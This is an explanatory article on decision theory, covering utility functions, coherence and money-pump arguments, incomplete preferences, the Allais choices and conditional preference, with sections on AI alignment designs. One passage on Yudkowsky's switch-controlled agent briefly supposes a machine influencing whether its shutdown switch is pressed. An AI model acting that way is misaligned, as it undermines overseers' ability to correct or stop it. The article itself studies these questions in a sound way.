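# Preference frameworks for agents: utility functions, conditional preferences and preferences that change

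## What does a utility function say about an agent's preferences?

A preference framework is the fixed procedure by which an agent works out which outcomes it prefers. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it chooses between options based on how it ranks their results. The simplest framework is a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers the option whose outcomes have the higher number on average. Other frameworks combine several utility functions. An agent might pursue one goal until some event occurs and a different goal afterwards, or treat the right goal as something it still has to find out. The theory comes mostly from philosophy and decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together. Some of the more elaborate frameworks come from researchers who wanted to describe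 machines whose goals people can still correct.

Most of these frameworks are built on utility functions. In modern decision theory, the numbers a utility function assigns represent how an agent ranks gambles, not amounts of happiness or worth.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preference

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares. For example, a café customer who cares only about which drink arrives faces three possible outcomes: tea (A), coffee (B) and milk (C).

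A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If a forgetful waiter brings tea (A) seven times in ten and milk (C) otherwise, then ordering from him is a lottery, written 0.7A + 0.3C. The plus sign means "or", since she gets one drink and not a blend. A drink she is sure to get counts as a lottery with probability 1. The prize in a lottery may itself be a lottery, and then only the final probabilities matter. Suppose a fair coin gives her tea on heads, and on tails a second toss between tea and milk. In the theory, this is the same as a 0.75 chance of tea and a 0.25 chance of milk.

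Preference is a relation between two lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from weak preference and uses it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when she ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. Indifference is a judgement that two options rank equally, so a customer who has no idea how coffee compares with milk, and weakly prefers neither to the other, is not indifferent between them.

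### The four axioms

In their 1944 book on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for numbers of this kind to represent them. In their usual modern form, these conditions are four axioms. In the table, A, B and C are any lotteries.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
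| Transitivity | If she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change their order. | If A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C for every probability p |

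Completeness and transitivity alone give only a ranking of the options, possibly with ties. Any numbers that are higher for preferred options and equal for tied ones represent this ranking, and only their order matters. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Vilfredo Pareto and other economists of the early twentieth century held that utility could only ever represent such a ranking. Had they been right, it would make no sense to choose between lotteries by average utility, since one set of numbers could favour one lottery and an equally good set could favour the other.

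Continuity and independence concern lotteries and supply what the ordering alone lacks. An agent satisfies continuity only if no outcome is so bad that she would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of it. Many people deny that they would take any risk of death for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

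To illustrate independence, suppose the customer prefers tea to coffee, but the kitchen will toss a coin and, if it lands heads, send her milk instead of what she ordered. She should still order tea, because her order only matters on tails, when she gets the drink she chose. She never gets both tea and milk, so it doesn't matter whether they go well together.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down the independence axiom, but Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) shows where they assumed it implicitly. The basic objects in their 1944 book are best understood as classes of lotteries that the agent considers equally good, and von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed these classes with probabilities as though they were single lotteries. That is legitimate only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one inside any mixture leaves the agent's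 ranking of the mixture unchanged, which is another form of independence. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash first published the condition in 1950, in the same issue of a journal, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion two years later. The omission matters because, as Fishburn and Wakker note, opponents of expected utility often attack this assumption.

### From preferences to numbers

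The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, is then as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

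L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The function u is also unique except for its scale and zero point. Another function v represents the same preferences if and only if v = a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

It is quick to check one half of the theorem, that an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They satisfy independence because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so a common chance of C adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison and doesn't change which is larger. They satisfy continuity because any number between two others is a weighted average of them.

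The harder half runs from the axioms to the numbers, and the proof works by building the function. Take the best and worst outcomes, tea and milk, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. (If the agent were indifferent between all outcomes, a constant function would do.) Now offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery between tea and milk. When the chance of tea is low she takes the coffee; when it is high she takes the lottery. By continuity there is a chance at which she is indifferent. Say it is 0.7. Then

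u(B) = 0.7·u(A) + 0.3·u(C) = 0.7·1 + 0.3·0 = 0.7.

It may not be obvious why a number found in this way should predict her preferences between other lotteries. Compare a fifty-fifty chance of coffee or milk with a 0.4 chance of tea and a 0.6 chance of milk. She ranks coffee level with 0.7A + 0.3C, so by independence one can put that lottery in place of the coffee:

0.5B + 0.5C ∼ 0.5(0.7A + 0.3C) + 0.5C = 0.35A + 0.65C

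Both options are now lotteries between tea and milk, and she prefers the one with the better chance of tea. The two chances, 0.4 and 0.35, are also the options' expected utilities. The same replacement works for a lottery with any number of outcomes. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in the best-or-worst lottery that the agent finds equally good.

The two reference points need not be the best and worst outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a method for assigning utilities to outcomes outside their range. Suppose the customer, for whom tea has utility 1 and milk 0, prefers hot chocolate to tea. We find a lottery between hot chocolate and milk that she likes exactly as much as tea. If the chance of hot chocolate is one half, its utility is 2, because half of 2 plus half of 0 is 1. For a drink she likes less than milk, we find a lottery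 between that drink and tea that she likes exactly as much as milk. If the chances are again equal, the drink has utility −1.

### Scale and offset

Replacing u with v = 10 + 5u changes the utility of tea from 1 to 15, coffee from 0.7 to 13.5 and milk from 0 to 10. The customer is still indifferent between coffee and the lottery that fixed its utility, because 0.7·15 + 0.3·10 = 13.5. The new expected utility of any lottery is 10 plus 5 times the old one, so the order of the lotteries cannot change. Neither the scale (the multiplier 5) nor the offset (the added 10) corresponds to anything in her preferences.

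A change that only keeps the outcomes in order, however, can alter the ranking of lotteries. Squaring the original utilities leaves tea at 1 and milk at 0 but lowers coffee from 0.7 to 0.49. A lottery with a 0.6 chance of tea and a 0.4 chance of milk, which she ranked below coffee, would now rank above it.

Schwarz compares utility with temperature, whose zero and unit are both conventions. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so it is meaningless to call the warmer day twice as hot. Ratios between differences stay the same when the scale changes, so coffee lies seven tenths of the way from milk to tea under both u and v. Decision theorists have argued over whether such a ratio measures how strongly the agent wants one thing over another or is a new kind of quantity that belongs to choices between lotteries, and the theorem does not settle the question.

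Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, so no outcome has an absolute level of utility. Milk got 0 because it was the worst drink on the list. The 0 does not mean that milk is worthless to her, and a negative number would not mean that it is painful.

The choice between u and v affects the result when two agents' utilities are added. Suppose a second customer has exactly the same preferences as the first, down to the 0.7, and there is one tea and one coffee to share between them. If u describes both customers, the total is 1.7 whoever gets the tea. If u describes the first and v the second, the total is 14.5 when the first gets the tea and 15.7 when the second does, though nobody's preferences have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with holidays, in which two people share every preference, including those between lotteries,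 but one finds the top option wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad. Comparing the two people requires a further assumption beyond their preferences.

### A summary of choices or part of a design

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can take utilities as basic and derive what the agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. The café example takes the second approach. The customer doesn't need to have numbers in her head or want to maximise anything. An observer who knows how she ranks a few lotteries can compute the 0.7 and use it to predict how she ranks others. Schwarz describes this as applying the rule of expected utility backwards, from choices to desires.

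A designer works in the opposite direction. She writes a utility function into a program, which computes the expected utility of each available action and takes the one with the highest. The numbers exist before any choice and help to cause it. If the program does the arithmetic exactly, its preferences satisfy the four axioms by construction, whereas a person's preferences have to be tested to find out whether they do.

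The difference is clear when the customer unexpectedly starts turning down lotteries she used to accept, because the observer may then have to revise the summary. But if the program does the same, the function in its code may be unchanged, so the designer looks for a bug or a change in the program's probability estimates.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish two roles for utility functions in artificial intelligence. Some machine-learning methods infer a utility function that would explain people's observed behaviour. A separate tradition uses expected utility maximisation as the standard for designing and analysing machines. Tan and colleagues doubt the first approach because people systematically depart from utility maximisation, and the second because a machine can be useful without having preferences that a single utility function can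 represent.

Even as a summary, a utility function is further from observed behaviour than it may look. Someone who takes the tea may be indifferent and have picked at random, and someone who takes an apple over a banana may have thought the banana was made of wax. Being offered a choice can also change what a person believes about her situation. Schwarz therefore distinguishes how an agent is disposed to choose from how she ranks the options given her present beliefs and desires, and holds that the theorem at best yields utilities from the ranking.

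Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while many economists have identified preference with choice itself. If preferences are choices, the completeness axiom holds automatically, because the agent must end up choosing something, but if they are judgements it can fail, because the agent may not have formed a judgement about some options.

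A function that fits an agent's preferences need not describe her psychology. A related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* object that the derived functions might not match what the agent actually believes and wants. The reply given there is that her having roughly those beliefs and desires would still be the best explanation of why the functions fit. That is a reasonable inference about a person, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

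### Preference frameworks and meta-utility functions

A designer doesn't have to define an agent's goals with a single utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Preference framework*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment theory that he last edited in 2017, defines a preference framework as a fixed algorithm for ranking terminal outcomes, the results the agent cares about for their own sake. Under this definition, the ranking can change through updating or in some other way.

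His central example is an agent that pursues one of two utility functions, U_X or U_Y, depending on whether someone has pressed its switch. For a coffee machine, U_X might be higher the more cups it brews, and U_Y higher the sooner it stands still. Pressing the switch may reverse the agent's ranking of outcomes, but the rule that determines which function it pursues stays the same.

The coffee machine also has a meta-utility function, which Yudkowsky's *Meta-utility function* describes as a preference framework composed of several simple utility functions, with facts or evidence settling which one applies. For the coffee machine, the deciding fact is the position of the switch. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an agent that learns the correct utility function from data about an ideal target, which is the utility function it would arrive at after seeing all accessible evidence. Every meta-utility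 function is a preference framework, but not every preference framework is a meta-utility function. A single utility function is a preference framework with nothing to compose, and so is a procedure that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, though no utility function could represent it. When utility functions are combined, their scale and offset can also affect the agent's choices. Multiplying U_X by five changes no choice for an agent that has only U_X, but it can change a great deal for an agent that must weigh U_X against U_Y.

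Yudkowsky wanted the broader term "preference framework" to avoid presuming that the whole arrangement amounts to a coherent utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. U_X and U_Y each yield preferences that satisfy the four axioms, but the machine's preferences may not once the rule has joined the two functions, especially if the machine can influence whether anyone presses the switch. The term also leaves open whether an agent ought to satisfy all four axioms, which philosophers dispute. He mentions a still more general term, "decision algorithm", for procedures that may not work by preferring outcomes at all.

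## Must a rational agent's preferences fit a single utility function?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms has a utility function, but it doesn't show why she should satisfy them. Defenders of the axioms usually argue that a clever trader can lead an agent who violates them to give up something she wants for nothing. This is the coherence argument, and its supporters often speak of coherence theorems. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia Yudkowsky wrote for, defines these as theorems stating that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way, or else she suffers some penalty.

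### Paying to go round in circles

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. No numbers can represent these preferences, since onion would need a higher number than itself. The customer is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, at no charge. She accepts both offers, so she has mushroom again and one penny less.

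Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy, refusing every swap, would have left her better off in some respect she cares about and worse off in none. A series of trades that exploits an agent's preferences in this way is called a money pump. It shows that something is wrong with the cycle, but not which of the three preferences she should give up. Three toppings can be ranked without ties in six ways, and a customer with any of these rankings would never pay to end up with the slice she started with.

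The customer might object that nobody told her which offers were coming. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks this is a fair complaint, because a trader who knows more than his victim can exploit a perfectly rational person. So suppose she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. At the third offer, she would swap onion for mushroom. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with mushroom, so she would refuse it, because she prefers the pineapple she would already have. The first offer is then a choice between keeping mushroom and getting pineapple for a penny. She pays the penny, refuses the second offer and ends up with a slice she prefers to the one she began with, so the pump fails.

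In Gustafsson's repaired version, the waiter asks for the money at the start. The customer has the mushroom slice and knows that he will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one. He will first offer to let her keep the mushroom for a penny. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for onion, and if she refuses again, for pineapple. She could keep the mushroom without paying by refusing all three offers, but she would accept the pineapple at the last one. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between onion now and pineapple later, and she would take the onion. This means her choice at the first offer is between keeping the mushroom for a penny and ending up with onion, so she pays the penny.

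For this to work, she must prefer mushroom to onion enough to pay something for the difference. It must also be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. At each offer, she must consider only what she can still get and ignore what she has already refused, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. The trades need only be possible, even if nobody is likely to meet such a waiter, because Gustafsson holds that whether a person is rational cannot depend on whom she happens to meet.

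An old objection to money pumps is that people can escape exploitation without becoming more rational. The customer could make it a policy never to deal with waiters. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that a newer kind of pump, designed to avoid such objections, is open to parallel ones. The lost penny is at best a symptom of irrationality. Gustafsson can accept that, because his target is the structure of the customer's preferences, which make it sensible to pay the penny at the first offer.

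### From money pumps to expected utility

Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that philosophers use money pumps to argue that agents ought to satisfy an axiom, while researchers in AI safety use them to argue that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The mere possibility of a money pump gives less support to the second argument, which is a prediction, because an agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing if it never meets anyone who exploits them.

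Thornley also reviewed the results that others had cited as coherence theorems and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem start from axioms about preference and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses from combinations of bets, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The closest result is the complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky credits to the statistician Abraham Wald and considers the real argument for expected utility. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

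Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his examples are only intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. A reviewer of his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that critics often attack the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the essay never mentions. The reviewer's point is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing theorem, so the case for expected utility rests on separate money pumps for separate axioms.

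Bales (2023) observes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents who violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than a gamble on A with any risk of C, however small. She would pay a penny to remove a one in ten risk of C from the gamble, and the same penny to remove a one in a million risk. Each payment removes a risk of C, so she is not guaranteed a loss, though her choices may look foolish.

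Completeness matters more, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity presuppose it, though his argument against cycles does not. An agent can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson likens such an agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum when asked without storing a list of sums.

### Gaps between options

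A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists when either is slightly improved. Thornley contrasts it with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Such a gap violates completeness, since she ranks neither option at least as high as the other.

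Let A be the egg, B the album and A⁻ the egg less a dollar. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between B and each of them. She starts with the egg. A dealer offers her the album in exchange, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. He then offers her A⁻ for the album, and since she doesn't prefer the album to A⁻, she may accept again, which leaves her with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

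Unlike the pizza customer, nothing forced her to pay. Thornley's remedy is for her never to choose an option that she ranks strictly below one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she keeps the album once she has given up the egg.

The rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards. It could do so only if every option still open were worse than one she had refused, and with foresight she would not have refused that one. The rule also cannot lead her to choose an option she likes less than one it forbids. By transitivity, anything worse than a forbidden option is also worse than the option she refused, so the rule forbids it too.

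Gustafsson agrees that a cautious agent can escape the two-step pump, but he has a longer one. The agent owns the egg and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping when she accepts:

1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg and pays nothing. At the fourth offer she has a gap, so she might accept or refuse. At the third she can have the album for certain, or go on and risk paying a dollar for it, with no chance of anything she prefers to the album. Being cautious, she takes the album. At the second she has a gap between the album and the egg less two dollars, so she might choose either. Refusing the first offer may therefore cost her two dollars instead of one, and can't get her anything she prefers to the egg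 less a dollar, so she pays the dollar.

Thornley's rule also protects her here. If she refused the album when it was free, she would not later pay one dollar for it, and if she refused to pay one dollar to keep the egg, she would not pay two. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the egg or the album, so she keeps her dollar.

The main question is whether an agent may let past refusals guide her present choice. Gustafsson argues that she may not, because once the egg is gone it is a sunk cost, and only her preferences between the remaining options should count. Thornley can answer that in a gap those preferences leave the choice open, so she can choose the option that protects her without acting against any of them. As a prediction about capable machines, the coherence argument fails if such machines could follow the rule, and Gustafsson's objection is that the rule lacks a rational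 basis, not that an agent couldn't follow it.

### Does the rule fill the gaps?

A sceptic might object that the rule is just a preference. After refusing the egg, the agent reliably chooses the album over the egg minus a dollar, and reliable choice is what many people mean by preference.

If the agent reaches the same pair without ever having turned down the egg, she may well take the egg less a dollar over the album, which an agent who preferred the album would not do. No single ranking of the egg, the album and the egg less a dollar predicts both choices, because they also depend on what she has already turned down.

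In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned the idea into a formal rule for choosing between plans. The agent picks a plan that is acceptable to her now and that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, as long as no cycle in her preferences contains a strict preference.

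Petersen then asks whether a long series of choices would gradually make her preferences complete. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water. If unforeseen options turn up along the way, the rule can exclude some choices that were open before. Petersen proves that the number of options the agent can't compare with one another sets a limit on this, so some gaps in her preferences always remain.

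One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent still completes her preferences under the proposal, only all at the start, when she settles on a plan. The objection is partly right. Under certainty, whichever acceptable plan she picks is also the best plan on some complete ranking that agrees with her strict preferences. We couldn't distinguish her from an agent who had that ranking all along by watching her carry out the plan. But her preferences didn't determine the ranking, and another agent with the same preferences might act on a different one.

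How much this matters depends on the purpose. Bales wants only to model how a machine will behave, and for that purpose he suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds. He takes Thornley to be asking whether the machine will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Thornley hopes to use gaps in an agent's preferences to design agents that accept being shut down.

### Several utility functions at once

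An agent with gaps can still have preferences orderly enough for mathematics. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that if she gives up completeness but keeps suitable versions of the other axioms, there is a utility function that gives a higher number to whatever she strictly prefers. One can't read her preferences back from it, however, because it may also give different numbers to two options when she has a gap between them. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions, U, in place of one:

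A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function u in U.

Where the functions disagree, she has a gap. Suppose U contains two functions, u₁ and u₂, and that she can also choose a watch.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 1 | 0 |
| Egg less a dollar | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Album | 0 | 1 |
| Watch | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between egg and album | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both functions rank the egg above the egg less a dollar, so she prefers the egg. They disagree about how the album ranks against either version of the egg, so she has a gap there. She also has gaps between the watch and the egg and between the watch and the album, yet she prefers a coin toss between the egg and the album to the watch. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set would not change any of these preferences or gaps, since the average agrees with both functions whenever they agree with each other. Petersen relies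 on a broader theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which pairs each function with its own set of probabilities and so also covers agents with imprecise beliefs.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell treat an agent with gaps in her preferences as a market of subagents, each with its own utility function. They describe an argument that the subagents will make contracts with one another, and that the agent will therefore tend to commit herself in advance or modify herself in ways that complete her preferences.

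An agent with two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, can have reason to act as if she had only one. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two deals she is offered. On heads she can give up 1 unit of u₁ to gain 3 units of u₂, and on tails she can give up 1 unit of u₂ to gain 3 of u₁. The two functions disagree about each deal by itself, so she prefers neither accepting nor refusing it and might refuse both. But a plan to accept both raises the expected value of each function by 1 (half of 3, minus half of 1), so it beats a plan to refuse both. She would also choose this plan if she maximized the sum of the two functions.

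She doesn't have to weigh u₁ and u₂ equally, though. A plan to accept only on heads changes u₁ by −0.5 and u₂ by +1.5, which is neither better nor worse than +1 on both. It is the best plan for someone who gives u₁ less than a quarter of the total weight. Planning ahead pushes her to act as if she had fixed weights, but it doesn't determine which weights.

### The Allais choices

People also break independence, as the economist Maurice Allais famously showed with pairs of gambles. Yudkowsky gives a simplified version:

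| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Pair 2 | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people choose A from the first pair and B from the second. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility m and $5 million utility f. Choosing A from the first pair requires m > 0.9f. Choosing B from the second requires 0.45f > 0.5m, or 0.9f > m. No utility function satisfies both conditions, however little utility the extra $4 million adds. Each option in the second pair is a fair coin toss between the option with the same letter in the first pair and nothing, so independence requires someone who prefers A in the first pair to prefer A in the second.

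The matching pump uses a switch that starts at A. If a coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she plays the option from the first pair that the switch is set to. Before the toss she is in effect facing the second pair, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, she faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Whichever way the coin lands, she would have spent less by leaving the switch alone.

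A player with foresight would know that she was going to switch back, so she would refuse to pay the first penny. As in the pizza example, a convincing money pump has to work even against a player with foresight. Gustafsson argues that there is such a pump against agents who violate independence, but only if their preferences are complete.

The player may also say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million would feel much worse than losing a long shot. If so, "nothing" is a different outcome in the two pairs, and her choices may be consistent. Yudkowsky accepts that people can care about such feelings but doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up a chance at millions.

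### Does every agent maximise something?

Without limits, this way of redescribing outcomes would let any behaviour count as maximising expected utility. Suppose an outcome is an entire history of the world, and a vending machine ignores its buttons and only blinks. If every history in which the machine blinks exactly as it does has utility 1, and all others have utility 0, the machine maximises expected utility. The pizza customer's preferences are no longer inconsistent either, if mushroom after a round of trades is a different outcome from mushroom at the start. The claim that rational agents maximise expected utility then seems trivial, because nothing an agent did could count against it.

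Gustafsson replies by restricting which outcomes count as different. Two descriptions give the same outcome if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but goes mountaineering when the only alternative is staying at home. Her preferences look like a cycle. But staying at home to avoid the mountains makes her a coward, and staying at home to avoid Rome does not. Since she may rationally care about cowardice, these are two outcomes and there is no cycle. The same defence doesn't work for the customer, because on Gustafsson's view it is irrational to care whether she could have kept the same slice for free. This reply works, but it means that applying the axioms, which were meant to leave tastes alone, requires a judgement about which differences are worth caring about.

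One can instead leave outcomes unrestricted and ask whether the utility function helps predict behaviour. An observer who knows that the customer cares about toppings and pennies can predict what she will do when the menu changes, but he could predict nothing if he knew only that she maximises some function of the history of the world. Bales treats the claim that the utility function is useful in this way as a separate premise of the coherence argument and, according to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, rejects it. Tan and colleagues likewise find expected utility only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave.

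Researchers have recently tried to meet this demand with language models. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between pairs of statements describing outcomes and fitted utility functions to their choices. The fit improved with model size, according to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models have more coherent values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but it also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a function to a fixed list of choices proves little. They took 100 outcomes from the original study, made seven versions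 of each, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the seven-version series and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini in 54.1%; with reasoning, the figures rose to 58.6% and 74.3%. The standard is strict, since a single small drop anywhere in a series counts as failure. The models were also forced to choose, so a model with a preferential gap had to pick arbitrarily, which can look like incoherence.

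## What does it mean for a preference to depend on an event?

A woman is going to a garden party and doesn't know whether it will rain. If it rains, she would rather have an umbrella than a parasol. This is a conditional preference, a ranking of options assuming a given event occurs. She also enjoys hot tea more when it rains, so the event changes how much the same cup is worth to her. And she hopes it stays dry, which is a preference about the event itself.

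These attitudes can vary independently. A farmer at the same party also wants an umbrella if it rains, but he hopes it will rain. Both of them want to be comfortable in any weather, and an umbrella does more for their comfort on a wet day. Rain gives them a reason to reach for one without changing what they value. The tea is different because the weather changes how much she enjoys it.

### Preference given an event

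Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities as well as utilities, starts from states, events and acts. A state specifies everything the agent is unsure about, an event is a set of states, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, taking the umbrella is an act that keeps the woman dry if it rains and leaves her carrying a useless umbrella if it doesn't.

Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, quotes Savage's example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. He concludes that he should buy now, even though he doesn't know who will win. This reasoning is the informal version of the sure-thing principle: if an agent prefers one act to another given that an event occurs, and also given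 that it doesn't, she should prefer the first act overall.

The principle relies on what the businessman would prefer if he knew the result. Savage defined such preferences using ordinary preferences between acts, because taking them as basic would have required further axioms about knowledge and possibility. To test whether an agent prefers f to g given E, we change both acts so that they have the same outcomes wherever E fails, and leave their outcomes unchanged where E occurs. She prefers f to g given E if she prefers the altered f to the altered g without knowing whether E occurs. Suppose a friend promises to lend the woman a parasol and look after whatever she brought if it is dry. Packing an umbrella and packing a parasol then have different outcomes only if it rains. If she prefers to pack the umbrella with this promise in place, she prefers it given rain.

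The friend could have promised a sun hat instead. Savage's definition gives a single answer only if the woman's ranking is the same whatever the two acts have in common outside E. His second postulate, P2, requires exactly this. Write f_E h for the act that has the outcomes of f if E occurs and those of h if it doesn't. Then for any acts f, g, h and k,

f_E h ≽ g_E h exactly when f_E k ≽ g_E k.

A café owner's preferences can violate P2. Each day she gives away one kind of drink, and she may make the choice depend on the weather. She wants to offer the same drink in any weather so that nobody complains.

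| Plan | If it rains | If it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Tea |
| 2 | Coffee | Tea |
| 3 | Tea | Coffee |
| 4 | Coffee | Coffee |

She prefers plan 1 to plan 2, and plan 4 to plan 3. So, given rain, she prefers to serve tea if she serves tea on dry days, and coffee if she serves coffee on dry days. We therefore can't state her preference given rain without mentioning what she serves on dry days.

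Liu uses preferences of this form to show that P2 is stronger than the informal principle. He counts an act as preferred given E only if the agent prefers it whatever the common outcomes are. The café owner therefore has no conditional preference between tea and coffee, so she violates P2 but not the informal principle, which never applies to her. P2 does justify the businessman's reasoning. Suppose an agent prefers f to g given E and also given that E doesn't happen. Replacing f's outcomes in E with those of g makes the act no better, and neither does replacing the remaining outcomes. The result is g, so by transitivity she ranks f at least as high as g.

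P2 is the counterpart for events of the independence axiom for lotteries, and people who make the Allais choices can violate it in the same way. Suppose a player faces Allais's first pair of gambles only if a coin lands tails. She may choose the riskier gamble when heads pays nothing, but the certain million when heads also pays a million, since she is then sure to end up rich. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Counterfactual Desirability*, attribute such choices to the fact that what could have happened often affects how good or bad the actual result is. That is a reason to doubt that P2 holds in general, unless the descriptions of outcomes include what the player missed. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* avoids Savage's construction by taking preference given an event as a basic notion.

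### When the event changes what things are worth

Savage also assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Robert Aumann questioned this in a letter published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His case concerns a man whose wife is gravely ill. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr Smith and develops the case in detail. Mrs Smith faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what her husband, a surgeon, really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

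The prizes are sums of money. If she lives, $x has utility x for him. If she dies, the utility of $x depends on how he would react to her death. Economists call utility that varies in this way state-dependent. Baccelli considers four ways he might react.

| Mr Smith as a widower | Utility of $x if she dies | What his bets suggest about her death |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | The answer changes with the size of the prize |
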